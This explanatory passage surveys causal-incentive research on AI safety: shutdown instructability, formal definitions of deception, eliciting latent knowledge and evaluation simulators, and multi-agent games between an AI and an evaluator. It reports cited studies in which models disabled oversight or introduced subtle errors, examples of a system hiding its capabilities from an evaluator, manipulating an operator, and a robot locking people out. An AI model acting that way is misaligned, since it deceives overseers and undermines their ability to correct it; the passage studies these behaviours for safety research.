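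CIRL fails if the system has the wrong model of the human. In another counterexample, the operator wants one of three options, numbered 0 to 2. Manipulation adds 1 to the number they report, with 2 wrapping round to 0, and also brings a small benefit. With a correct model of this effect, a CIRL system manipulates the operator, reverses the shift, and gets an expected utility slightly above 2/3. But if manipulation shifts the report by 2 instead, the system always chooses wrongly and expected utility falls to −2/3. (The paper's text describes this second operator as immune to manipulation, but the caption and the optimal policy fit only if the report shifts by a different amount.) A system that does not manipulate and does what the operator asks gets 2/3 in both cases.

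Carey and Everitt also propose maximising any reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. If some policy meets these constraints, the resulting system is shutdown instructable by definition. But vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function, and a designer who could specify that function would have much less need for a shutdown button. In 2023 they concluded that no earlier algorithm made a system accept correction across all plausible toy examples. They suggested that debates between AI advisers might help overseers stay vigilant, and penalties for large or irreversible effects might help with caution.

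### A causal definition of deception

A common philosophical definition says that to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one does not hold oneself. Ward, Everitt, Belardinelli and Toni turned this into a causal definition in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), using a model with several agents. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it as follows. An agent S deceives another agent T about a proposition φ if

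1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false; and
3. S does not believe φ.

Intention is defined roughly as it is for single agents. S intends to bring about T's decision if S would have been content with an alternative policy had that decision been guaranteed anyway. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. Both tests use only behaviour, so they can in principle apply to systems whose internal workings nobody understands.

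Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a war game between two players, S and T. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S defends or retreats, and T sees this and decides whether to attack. T earns 1 for attacking a weak S or leaving a strong one alone. S earns 2 if T does not attack, and separately earns 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

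In equilibrium, S always defends and T attacks only if S retreats. S then earns 3 when strong and 2 when weak, an average of 2.9. If S honestly retreated when weak, T would attack and S would earn 1, lowering the average to 2.8. When S is weak, the proposition that S is strong satisfies all the clauses.

- *Intention.* If T were certain not to attack, S would earn 3 every time by being honest, which is more than 2.9. So S defends in order to prevent an attack.
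- *T's false belief.* T holds back, as it would if it had seen that S was strong, and it would have attacked if it had seen that S was weak.
- *S's lack of belief.* S does not act on the proposition that it is strong, because it would defend in either case.

By the criterion for intent, S can deceive T only if the graph, with T's policy held fixed, has a directed path from S's decision through T's decision to S's utility. T also must not observe the fact in question, because an agent that saw the truth and responded to it would not act as though it were false. If the graph fails either condition, no choice of functions makes S deceptive.

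When a graph admits deception, it usually admits honest communication too, because both use the same path. Sahbane and colleagues use two games to show that making S's objective ignore this path can prevent deception but can also end useful communication. In the war game, a path-specific objective that ignores S's influence on T makes S honest, since S then earns reward only for defending when strong and retreating when weak. In the other game, T bets on a number (0, 1 or 2) that only S can see. S is rewarded when T is right, but one time in ten it can earn more by making T bet on a particular wrong number. T is still right 90% of the time when S is deceptive. If S's objective ignores its influence on T, S has no reason to report anything, so T can only guess and is right a third of the time.

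Their alternative is a *shield*, which checks each candidate policy against the definition of deception and rejects any that meet it. With the shield, S learns to report the number honestly in both situations. But the shield needs the whole model, including its functions, and a safe policy to start from. It also checks every possible setting of the random variables, which Sahbane and colleagues acknowledge may be impractical in larger games. They ran it only on these two games, with T's policy fixed.

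### Testing language models for deception

The belief clauses are the hardest to apply. In the war game, S can see its own strength but defends regardless, so by the behavioural definition it has no belief about its strength. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming by AI systems, sets a higher standard, requiring a deceiver to privately keep an accurate representation of the facts while misleading someone else. S's behaviour in equilibrium does not show that it has such a representation. An experimenter could find out by guaranteeing that T will not attack, because S would then retreat when weak and defend when strong.

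The equivalent experiment on a language model is harder to interpret, because the added sentence may change more than the outcome, as it did when GPT-4 refused to translate the instructions for an explosive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If a model stops lying to a customer once the experimenter adds that the customer will buy the product anyway, it may have been lying to make the sale, or it may now be playing a different character.

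The 2023 paper that introduced the causal definition included experiments on language models, according to Causal Incentives, the research group behind much of this work. Later studies have found more elaborate behaviour. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) cites tests by Meinke and colleagues in which five models that are now old disabled oversight mechanisms or introduced subtle errors into their work. Since no one had trained these models to deceive, Starace and colleagues conclude that they did so as a means to other goals.

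That conclusion requires evidence about intention, and a false or harmful output is not enough by itself. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) distinguishes a model that repeats a falsehood because its training data made it likely from one that chooses the falsehood because it will mislead. Both can cause the same harm, so a regulator may reasonably treat them alike. But a remedy for common misconceptions probably won't stop a model that misleads people on purpose. Under the causal definition, a model has not been shown to intend a listener's response if it would say the same thing even when that response was guaranteed.

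### Getting a system to report what it knows

A system can withhold the truth without intending to deceive if it learned in training to say what its evaluators would accept. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which is how to train a capable AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about facts that its developers cannot check.

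*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) models the problem as a causal influence diagram (CID). In its example, a system receives weather measurements and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the measurements, but neither the system nor its developers observe it directly. The developers can reward correct answers about temperature by comparing them with the measurements. They cannot do the same for sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the training score.

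An answer is *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it is the value the system considers most probable given what it observes. If the system gives rain a probability of 40%, fog 35% and sun 25%, "rain" is the honest answer even though it is probably false. Truthfulness depends on the CID of the real world, and honesty depends on a second CID that represents the system's beliefs. Friedl and colleagues assume that both diagrams contain the same variables and that the system is not mistaken about what it observes.

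They first prove a hopeful result, that a sufficiently capable system's honest answers are exactly the truthful ones if its observations are enough to determine the correct answer. The proof uses an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, that any system choosing almost optimally under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have an almost correct causal model of that environment. A perfectly correct model would assign the true answer a probability of 1, so a model close enough to it assigns more than one half, which makes the true answer the system's best guess.

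The result holds for almost all environments with one decision and one utility, provided that changes in the environment can change the best policy and that the decision does not affect the utility through other variables. The last condition excludes forecasts that influence their own outcomes.

### When the evaluator can be wrong

In practice, an evaluator, human or automated, has to judge the answers. Let Y be the truth, E the evaluator's verdict and D the system's answer. The system scores 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, the system judges whether pieces of code are correct, and the evaluator is a human engineer.

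Suppose the engineer is wrong about 5% of the training examples. If the mistakes are random and the system cannot predict them, the best it can do is answer honestly, which scores 0.95. But if the mistakes all come from overlooking one kind of bug, the system can score 1 by saying that code with that bug is correct. Friedl and colleagues prove that when an evaluator makes such learnable mistakes during training, every system that maximizes the training score is dishonest. They call such a system an *evaluation simulator* because it reports what the evaluator would believe.

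The impossibility theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. For example, the engineer might judge every training example correctly but miss subtle bugs in code written to fool people.

| | True status | Engineer's verdict | Honest system | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: working code | correct | correct | correct | correct |
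| Training: obvious bug | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| After training: subtle bug | incorrect | correct | incorrect | correct |

The proof has three steps.

1. During training, the evaluator's verdict always matches the truth, so rewarding agreement with the evaluator and rewarding the truth make the same policies optimal.
2. A system that aims to agree with the evaluator therefore gets a perfect training score. If the training method is indifferent between systems that are optimal in training, it may produce this one.
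3. In a situation where the evaluator would be wrong, this system gives the evaluator's answer instead of its own best guess.

The theorem shows that training *may* produce an evaluation simulator. It gives no probability, and it depends mostly on the assumption of indifference. In the abstract, Friedl and colleagues claim more broadly that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour can guarantee an honest agent. Such a strategy might still favour honest systems, for example if honesty were easier to learn than a detailed model of the evaluator. However, Friedl and colleagues define indifference partly by what the developers know, so developers who cannot rule out a simulator cannot treat a perfect training score as proof of honesty. This conclusion is weaker than the paper's title suggests, but it is enough to undermine a safety case that rests only on test results. Friedl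 and colleagues also say that their results cover systems without goals of their own, such as the "Scientist AI" that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025.

The graph contributes little here. A missing arrow from the truth to the evaluator shows that the evaluator has to infer the answer. Whether it ever infers wrongly, and whether a system could learn to predict its errors, depends on functions that the graph doesn't specify. The honest system and the simulator also have the same information and the same training diagram, but they have come to maximise different utility functions. The criteria for incentives assume that a system maximises the utility drawn in the diagram, which is uncertain here.

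Developers could avoid the theorem's conclusion in several ways. They could find a training method that reliably favours honest systems, or train on the situations that the evaluator would otherwise misjudge and supply correct verdicts for them. Better instruments can help with those verdicts by making hidden facts observable, as when Johann Galle saw Neptune through a telescope in 1846, after astronomers had inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Friedl and colleagues also suggest using interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to give feedback on what a system believes as well as what it says. This would require developers to recognise its beliefs. If the system divides the world into variables that do not correspond to theirs, it is not even clear what an honest answer to their questions would be.

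## Several decisions and several agents

Most of the criteria so far apply to a single decision, but many AI systems act repeatedly and interact with people and other systems that also make decisions. When there is more than one decision, the policy at one can affect whether an incentive exists at another.

Carey illustrates this with a combination lock whose code is (9, 9). An agent sets the first dial to a digit D and the second to a digit D′, so the dials' positions are S = D and S′ = D′. The agent's utility is 1 if the lock opens and 0 otherwise. The second decision has an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on S′ when the first dial is at 9, because the lock then opens only if the second dial is at 9 too. There is no such incentive when the first dial is at 8, because the lock then stays shut wherever the second dial is.

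Each of two wrong digits can also be a best choice given the other. Under the policy (8, 8), changing either digit alone gains nothing, although changing both to the correct digits would open the lock. Finding an optimal policy therefore requires considering the decisions together.

### Incentives under all or some policies

Carey tests for an incentive at one decision by fixing a policy for all the other decisions, which leaves a single-decision problem, and applying the earlier definition to it. An incentive is *A-optimal* if it is present for all optimal policies and *E-optimal* if it is present for at least one (E stands for "exists"). The terms *A-pre-optimal* and *E-pre-optimal* apply the same tests to all policies, not only the optimal ones.

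These can differ, for example, when a faulty lock has the same code but also opens whenever the first dial is at 0. The policy (9, 9) is still optimal, but so is any policy that sets the first dial to 0.

| Kind of ICI on the second dial | Present for | Ordinary lock | Faulty lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-pre-optimal | all policies | no | no |
| A-optimal | all optimal policies | yes | no |
| E-optimal | some optimal policy | yes | yes |
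| E-pre-optimal | some policy | yes | yes |

An incentive of one kind in the table also belongs to every kind listed below it. The difference between the first two kinds matters when a system is tested during training. A system that still sets the first dial to 8 has no ICI on the second dial, but it acquires one as soon as it learns the first digit.

The criteria for single decisions can still rule out all four kinds of incentive. The designer treats the other decisions as chance nodes and applies the criterion as before. If it rules out an incentive, the incentive is absent whatever functions those nodes have. It is therefore absent under any policy for the other decisions, because a policy is one choice of those functions. For example, no directed path leads from the second decision to the first dial, so the second decision has no ICI on the first dial under any policy. But if the criterion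 does not rule out an incentive, that shows only that the incentive is present in some model under some policy for the other decisions, and that policy may be foolish.

### What an agent can afford to forget

If the agent cannot see the first dial when it sets the second, the best rule for the second dial depends on the agent's policy for the first. If it can see the first dial, the best rule is the same whatever that policy is: choose 9 if the first dial is at 9, and any digit otherwise. The agent can therefore work out this rule before it chooses the first digit. Working backwards from the last decision in this way is called backward induction.

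An agent has *perfect recall* if, at every decision, it observes all its earlier decisions and everything it observed when it made them. *Solubility* is a weaker condition that allows the agent to forget whatever is irrelevant to its later decisions. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses three small diagrams to show the possibilities for two decisions, D₁ and D₂.

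- *Perfect recall:* D₂ observes both D₁ and the earlier observation O.
- *Soluble, without perfect recall:* D₂ does not observe the earlier observation O₁. However, D₂ can affect only the utility U₂, and O₁ is independent of U₂ given D₂ and its own observations, S and O₂.
- *Insoluble:* Neither decision observes the other, and each may contain information that would help the other to influence the utility U.

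The formal test adds to each decision Dᵢ a new parent Πᵢ, which stands for the policy at that decision. A diagram is soluble if the decisions have an order in which, for every Dᵢ,

{Π₁, …, Πᵢ₋₁} ⊥ U(Dᵢ) | Dᵢ and its observations,

where U(Dᵢ) contains the utilities downstream of Dᵢ. The agent can then choose the best rule for each decision without knowing its rules for the earlier ones. When the first dial is hidden, the path Π₁ → D → S → U stays open. The corresponding path from the second dial stays open too, so no order works and the lock is insoluble. When the agent can see the first dial, that observation closes the path and the lock is soluble.

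### A complete criterion for soluble diagrams

The requisite-observation test extends to soluble diagrams, but the designer has to repeat it, because deleting one nonrequisite link can make another link nonrequisite. Nilsson and Lauritzen showed in 2000 that the order of deletion does not affect the final graph, and that the deleted links have no value in any model. Van Merwijk et al. proved the converse for chance variables. If the link from a chance variable X to a decision D remains after all the deletions, then X is material for D in at least one model with that graph.

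The proof for single decisions does not extend to several decisions, because a later decision can make an earlier observation unnecessary. Suppose a researcher at an archive orders file 0 or file 1 on Monday and submits a report on Tuesday. A coin showing 0 or 1 lies on the desk on both days. We want a model in which the researcher needs to look at the coin on Monday. The earlier construction would give the researcher a utility of 1 if the report matches the coin. But the researcher can get that by ordering either file and looking at the coin on Tuesday.

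van Merwijk and colleagues solve this by rewarding the later decision for passing on what the earlier one did. In the archive, let each file contain a random bit, and let only the file ordered on Monday arrive. Tuesday's report names a file and gives its bit. It earns 1 if the bit is correct and another 1 if the file's number matches the coin. A researcher who sees the coin on Monday orders the matching file and earns 2. One who does not see it until Tuesday will have ordered the wrong file half the time. The best report is then to name the matching file and guess its bit, which earns 1.5 on average. Overall the researcher averages 1.75, so seeing the coin on Monday is worth 0.25. The general proof builds a similar reward for every later decision that the information passes through, and then solves the decisions in reverse order.

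The criterion is not complete for the memory of a past *decision*. If the agent can see the first dial, the link from the first decision to the second remains after the deletions, because the first dial affects the utility. But the link has no value, because an agent that plans to set both dials to 9 does not need to check the first one.

As an application, van Merwijk and colleagues analyse a model in which a person suggests an action at each step and the AI system observes only that suggestion. The suggestion can be material. This agrees with Milli and colleagues' earlier claim that such a system can learn about its reward from a person's orders.

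### When the agent forgets something useful

In an insoluble diagram, an earlier decision can serve as a message to a later one. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, give an example with a fair coin. The first decision-maker sees the coin, and the second sees only the first decision. The reward is 1 if the second decision matches the coin and 0 otherwise. If both decision-makers copy what they see, the reward is always 1. If the second could not see the first decision, the reward would average 0.5 at best, so the link between the decisions is material. Earlier criteria could not settle whether the link can be material in this graph.

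The most powerful of these criteria, from a 2020 paper by Lee and Bareinboim, uses the fact that under a deterministic policy, the observations available at a decision determine the choice made there, so it can show that remembering the first dial is useless. The criterion for soluble diagrams cannot show this. Lee and Bareinboim's criterion is sound, but it relies on several separation conditions, and nobody had shown whether all of them are necessary.

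Carey and colleagues prove that the first condition is necessary for a wide class of graphs. They assume that every decision can affect the outcome, and that every observation passes the single-decision test and is connected to the outcome even given all the decisions and all the other observations. Under these assumptions, every observation is material in at least one model with that graph.

The main obstacle in the proof is that one decision can pass on information that makes another decision's observation redundant. Suppose the final decision-maker has to name a hidden bit and sees a coin. An intermediary sees the coin and its XOR with the hidden bit, works out the hidden bit and passes it on, so the final decision-maker no longer needs the coin. Carey and colleagues prevent this by hiding more information than the intermediary can pass on. In their modified model there are two hidden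 bits, and the coin determines which one the intermediary sees. The intermediary can send only one bit, and the final decision-maker has to name a position and the bit hidden there. The final decision-maker can always succeed if they see the coin, but at most 75% of the time if they don't.

In 2024 it was still not known whether the other conditions of the 2020 criterion are also necessary. Carey and colleagues present some graphs for which they find it difficult to construct a suitable model. These graphs might eventually show that the criterion is incomplete. A designer can rely on the criterion when it rules out an observation in an insoluble diagram. When it does not, the observation may be useful in some model, or the criterion may be too weak to rule it out.

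### Solving a long problem in stages

Backward induction also helps with long problems that divide into stages. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) begins with a consumer who decides how much to spend in each of two periods. Suppose the consumer has 100 and no later income, savings grow by 10%, and total utility is ln c₁ + (2/3) ln c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the amounts spent. Spending everything is best in the second period, so the consumer can replace c₂ with 1.1(100 − c₁) and choose only c₁. The best choice is to spend 60 and save 40, which leaves 44 for the second period. The second decision requires no memory of the first period, because only the bank balance still matters.

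Benthall and Lujan generalise this to a *structural causal decision model*, which adds two features to a structural causal influence model (SCIM). It can limit the available choices, so that the consumer cannot spend more than they have. It can also contain root variables without a probability distribution, so that one model's output can become another's input. A *structural causal decision process* repeats such a model over time, with a variable that determines the weight given to later rewards. Benthall and Lujan show that these models can be joined and taken apart, and that splitting them into successive stages makes optimal rules faster to compute.

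Benthall and Lujan also prove that structural causal decision processes can represent more than partially observable Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent that sees only part of its surroundings. That model assumes that the agent forms rational beliefs from its observations. A structural causal decision process can instead model how the agent forms memories, so that remembering something lowers the agent's utility and the agent has to decide whether it is worthwhile. The 2026 version covers only one agent, and they leave extending it to several agents for later work.

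### Games on a graph

A *multi-agent influence diagram* (MAID) assigns each decision and each utility node to one of several agents. Every agent chooses a policy for its decisions to maximise the expected sum of its own utilities. A policy is a *best response* if the agent could not do better while the others keep their policies. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every agent's policy is a best response to the others. If two agents each control one dial of the lock and both earn 1 when it opens, (9, 9) is a Nash equilibrium, but so is (8, 8).

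Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced MAIDs in 2001, along with a way to order the decisions for solving. One decision is *strategically relevant* to another if the best rule for the second can depend on the rule at the first. The graphical test resembles the one for solubility. It adds a policy parent to the first decision and checks whether, given the second decision and its observations, any path is open from that parent to a utility that the second decision can affect and its agent cares about. The *relevance graph* has an arrow from the first decision to the second whenever such a path exists. One can solve the decisions one at a time by following the arrows, except that decisions in a cycle have to be solved together. A diagram with a single agent is soluble exactly when its relevance graph has no cycles.

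*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) describes a game between an AI system and a human evaluator. The system has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise, and both players know which. The system reports "high" or "low", and the evaluator then decides whether to deploy it. The system earns 1 if the evaluator deploys it and −1 if not. The evaluator earns 1 for deploying a system that reported truthfully, −5 for deploying one that lied, and 0 for not deploying.

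The evaluator can see whether the report is true, so its best rule is to deploy after a true report and not after a false one, whatever the system's policy is. The system's best response is then to tell the truth. These policies form a Nash equilibrium in which both players always earn 1. The relevance graph has a single arrow, from the evaluator's decision to the system's, so one can solve for the evaluator's policy first.

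Now suppose the evaluator cannot see the capabilities and wants to deploy only weak systems, earning 1 for deploying a weak one and −5 for a strong one. Truthful reporting is no longer part of an equilibrium, because the evaluator would reject every system that reported "high", so a strong system would gain by lying. In one equilibrium, the system always reports "low" and the evaluator deploys it only after that report, which earns the evaluator 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 on average. If more than one system in six were strong, the evaluator would do better to deploy none.

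The relevance graph now has arrows in both directions, because what the evaluator can infer from a report of "low" depends on how the system decides what to report. In the influence diagram, the report is a collider between the system's policy and its capabilities, so observing the report opens a path from that policy to the evaluator's utility.

### Agents with different beliefs about the game

An AI system may be mistaken about which game it is playing. In an example from Foxabbott and colleagues, the evaluator is testing honesty, as in the first game, but the system believes it is being tested for dangerous capabilities, as in the second. The system always reports "low", and the evaluator, who can see the truth, refuses to deploy the system when it is strong. The system earns 0.8 on average instead of the 1 it could have earned by being honest. This outcome is not an equilibrium of either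 game.

To represent such cases, Foxabbott and colleagues define *incomplete information MAIDs*. These contain several models, each consisting of a MAID and each agent's beliefs about which model is correct. The example needs only two models, one true and one false. In the true model, the evaluator is certain of the true model and the system is certain of the false one. In the false model, both are certain of the false one. Together, the two models describe an endless series of beliefs about beliefs, in which the system believes that the evaluator also believes the test is a capability test, that the evaluator believes the system believes this, and so on.

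Most earlier theories assume that agents start from the same prior beliefs and differ only because they have received different information. That assumption cannot hold here, because the evaluator is certain that the true model is true, while the system gives it a probability of 0 in both models, and a common prior would have to do the same.

Foxabbott and colleagues prove that a Nash equilibrium exists if everything in the models is finite and the agents have perfect recall, but they do not consider it a realistic prediction. An agent's policy must be a best response given its own beliefs, but not given the beliefs that others attribute to it. In the example, the evaluator's policy also has to specify what to do in the false model. Because the evaluator gives that model a probability of 0, a policy that deploys at random there still counts as a best response. The system would then have to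 expect random deployment from an evaluator that it believes is rational and shares its view of the game.

Their alternative limits how many levels of belief an agent considers. At the lowest level, an agent takes the other agents' policies as fixed and chooses a best response. At each higher level, it works out what agents one level down would do and responds to that. In the capability test, for example, we could start with a system that reports truthfully. An evaluator who expects this deploys only systems that report "low". A system that expects such an evaluator always reports "low". An evaluator who expects that system still deploys it, because deploying earns 0.4 on average. The starting policy is assumed, and a different one might lead to different behaviour.

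### Rivals who react

Lewis Hammond and five co-authors introduced *causal games* in 2023. These are MAIDs in which every arrow stands for direct causation, which an ordinary MAID doesn't require. Causal Incentives describes them as a single framework for causal and game-theoretic reasoning. They can be used to study how an intervention would change a game, which depends on whether the other agents learn of the intervention before they choose their policies.

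A model from Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, shows why this matters. Several countries choose how much to pollute. Country c chooses the amount q_c and has utility

A_c q_c − B_c q_c² − D_c Q²,

where Q is the total pollution and A_c, B_c and D_c are positive constants. With invented numbers, let there be two countries with A = 12, B = 1 and D = 1. Each country's best response is 3 minus half of what the other emits, so in equilibrium each emits 2.

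If a tax lowers country 1's A to 6, country 1 emits 0 and country 2 emits 3 in the new equilibrium. Country 2 emits more, although the two countries choose at the same time and the graph has no directed path from the tax to country 2's emissions. If country 2 did not know about the tax, it would still emit 2, and country 1 would emit 0.5. Anyone who held country 2's policy fixed would therefore predict total pollution of 2.5 instead of 3.

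A rival's reaction can also create an incentive. Suppose that country 1 can announce a binding policy before country 2 chooses. Without the tax, country 1's best policy is to emit 3.6. Country 2 then cuts its emissions to 1.2, and country 1's utility rises from 4 to 7.2. Country 1 pollutes more, partly to make country 2 pollute less. The single-agent criterion nevertheless rules out an ICI on country 2's emissions, because no path leads to them from country 1's decision. To show country 1's influence in the graph, Hammond and his co-authors add mechanism variables, which here stand for the countries' policies.

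The same thing can happen inside a single AI system. Many reinforcement learning systems consist of a *critic*, which learns to predict the reward of each action, and an *actor*, which chooses actions to maximise the critic's prediction. The graph contains the path action → state → reward, but the actor's utility is the prediction, which depends only on the action and the critic. The critic's utility is the accuracy of its predictions, which depends on the reward, but its decision does not affect the state. By the single-agent criterion, neither has an incentive to control the state.

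Yet the whole system behaves as if it had one. In the original recommender example, ordinary posts get 2 clicks and polarising posts get 4, because polarising posts change the user's opinion. The critic learns these numbers, and the actor chooses polarising posts. If the user's opinion stopped responding to posts, polarising posts would get only 1 click. The critic would learn this, and the actor would change to ordinary posts. The system therefore polarises users because of the effect on their opinions, although neither of its parts has an ICI on them. (This assumes that the critic is accurate about actions the actor never takes. Otherwise it might go on underestimating polarising posts, and the actor would never try them.)

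### When a group counts as one agent

Jørgensen and colleagues resolve the actor-critic case by showing that two models can both be correct at different levels of detail. The detailed model has an actor and a critic, while the coarse model has one agent, whose action affects the state and whose utility is the reward.

As with the bird that pecks at red things, the coarse model is a valid abstraction if corresponding interventions have the same effect in both models, but here the interventions change mechanisms. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this condition holds for their one-step actor-critic system, and that the single agent in the coarse model always makes a best response with the reward as its utility. The coarse model's graph contains a directed path from the action through the state to the reward, so the criterion now admits an ICI on the state.

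Their definition of an agent depends only on behaviour. Something is an agent if, whenever the rest of the model changes, it responds as a rational decision-maker with a certain utility function would. Anything meets this definition if the utility function is constant, so a *non-trivial* agent must also behave differently in at least two situations. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a group whose members never adapt to anything cannot form a non-trivial agent, as long as the coarse model still distinguishes everything the group can observe. This result rules out few of the cases that worry safety researchers, because AI systems that learn do adapt.

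To measure how far a group resembles a single agent, they simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. The citizens of each country vote on its level of pollution, and the experimenters change how much individual citizens value pollution, as a tax might. A neural network then predicts the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with a utility function like the one above. The baseline always predicts that pollution levels stay the same.

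| Voting method | Error when countries are agents | Baseline error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The first method uses payments to make honest voting worthwhile and selects the level that gives the citizens the highest total utility. The sum of the citizens' utility functions has the same form as the country's utility function, so the country acts like a single agent. The small error probably comes from the estimation. The median vote does not maximise total utility, but treating each country as an agent still predicts its results well. When a random citizen decides, the country has no stable preferences for the network to learn. Part of the prediction error in this case is also unavoidable, because nobody can predict which citizen will be chosen.

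## Choosing the variables and finding the agent

The graphical criteria take the diagram as given. But two people can draw different diagrams of the same system and so disagree about its incentives, even if both diagrams predict its behaviour correctly.

Suppose a variable W always copies a decision D, which is 0 or 1. If the utility is written as U = W + D, the diagram has an arrow from W to U and shows an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on W. If it is written as U = 2D, the diagram has no such arrow and shows no ICI on W, even though every policy has the same outcome in both models.

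Only an experiment can show which modeller is right, as with the two recommender models that predicted the same clicks. The experiment must set W separately from D, so Everitt and colleagues require fully causal arrows. Both diagrams satisfy Heckerman and Shachter's 1994 definition, which requires only that the decisions make no further difference to a variable once we know its parents. If D is the only parent of U, this condition holds automatically, because no decision can still vary once we know D.

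The weaker 1994 definition is enough for a decision analyst, who only has to choose between D = 0 and D = 1. Everitt and colleagues note that it becomes as strong as theirs if the modeller gives every variable an extra decision as a parent. For example, if an extra decision can set W to 0 while D stays at 1, then U = W + D falls to 1, and the 1994 definition also requires the arrow from W to U. The two definitions therefore differ in which interventions the modeller has to consider.

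### One program, two diagrams

Carey describes a harder case, which he credits to Paul Christiano. A Q-learner is a reinforcement learning program that estimates the reward each action will bring in each state and takes the action with the highest estimate. Suppose a Q-learning cleaning robot can lock the door of the room it is working in. Its reward is 10 if nobody disturbs it and 5 if somebody does, minus 1 if it locks the door. People come in whenever the door is open. After training, the robot's estimates are 9 for locking the door and 5 for leaving it open, so it locks the door.

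If we draw the robot as one agent that maximises its reward, the diagram contains the path

decision → next state of the room → reward,

and the graph admits an ICI on the next state. But we can also draw only the part of the program that picks the higher estimate. Its utility is the estimate, which depends on the current state and the decision. The next state is then not on any path from the decision to utility, so keeping people out is only a side-effect. The program and the room are the same in both diagrams.

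Carey warns that a harmful influence may be finely tuned to the objective even when the diagram shows it as a side-effect. The robot's behaviour after retraining would reveal this. If everybody had a key, locking the door would earn only 4, and a retrained robot would leave it open, whereas a robot that locked the door for some unrelated reason would keep locking it. Adding the estimator to the diagram as a second agent, with accuracy as its utility, does not help, because the same variables still meet the criterion for an instrumental control incentive (ICI). The actor-critic system has the same problem.

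### Agents as systems that adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes experiments to identify which parts of a system are agents. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets the most profitable price is an agent, because it would change the price if its customers became more sensitive to it. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly is not an agent, even though no object would block the water better, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

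The rock is a problem for an earlier definition by Orseau and colleagues (2018), under which a system is an agent if its behaviour can be described more briefly as the pursuit of an objective. Kenton and colleagues object that the definition considers only what the system actually does, so it may count accidental successes. It also cannot identify an agent that makes a single yes-or-no choice, because that agent's policy is already too short to compress.

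To make their own definition exact, they give each ordinary variable V a *mechanism variable* Ṽ, which represents how V depends on its parents. The mechanism of a decision is its policy, and the mechanism of a chance variable is its function or probability table. Arrows can also run between mechanism variables. An arrow X̃ → D̃ means the policy for D would be different if X behaved differently.

In repeated trials, intervening on a mechanism means making a change that lasts through many trials. The experimenter waits for any learning to settle and then observes the new policy. An intervention on an ordinary variable affects only one later trial, so the agent has no chance to adapt. Similarly, telling Mr Jones about the new turf before he settles on a policy is an intervention on a mechanism, while laying it without telling him is an intervention on an ordinary variable.

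The usual assumption is that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. An agent's policy violates this assumption, and Kenton and colleagues use the violation to detect agents. They also warn that methods relying on this assumption may fail on data that agents helped to generate, such as sociological data.

### Finding the mouse

The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right (D), but the floor is icy, so its position (X) is the chosen square with probability 0.75 and the opposite square otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if not. The experimenter knows the variables D, X and U and can change their mechanisms, but does not assume there is an agent.

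1. *Find the arrows.* For each pair of variables, including the mechanism variables, the experimenter holds all the others fixed, changes one of the pair and checks whether the other responds. This gives D → X → U, an arrow from each mechanism to its own variable, and the arrows X̃ → D̃ and Ũ → D̃.
2. *Label the terminal arrows.* An arrow W̃ → Ṽ is *terminal* if Ṽ still responds to W̃ when W no longer affects anything downstream, and stops responding when V no longer affects anything downstream.
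3. *Classify the variables.* A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. The rest are chance variables. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

The table gives the results for a mouse that learns about each lasting change and always makes the best choice.

| Lasting change | Chance of cheese, going right | Chance of cheese, going left | What the mouse does |
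|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.3 | goes right |
| Cheese on the left with probability 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | goes left |
| Ice reverses the choice with probability 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.7 | goes left |
| Mouse gets cheese half the time in either square | 0.5 | 0.5 | ignores changes to the ice |
| Mouse always ends up on the right | 0.9 | 0.9 | ignores changes to the cheese |

The arrow Ũ → D̃ is terminal. Nothing is downstream of U, and the mouse stops responding to the cheese once its choice has no effect. The arrow X̃ → D̃ is not terminal, because the mouse cares about its position only as a means of getting cheese and ignores the ice once its position makes no difference to whether it gets any. The procedure therefore classifies D as a decision, U as its utility and X as a chance variable.

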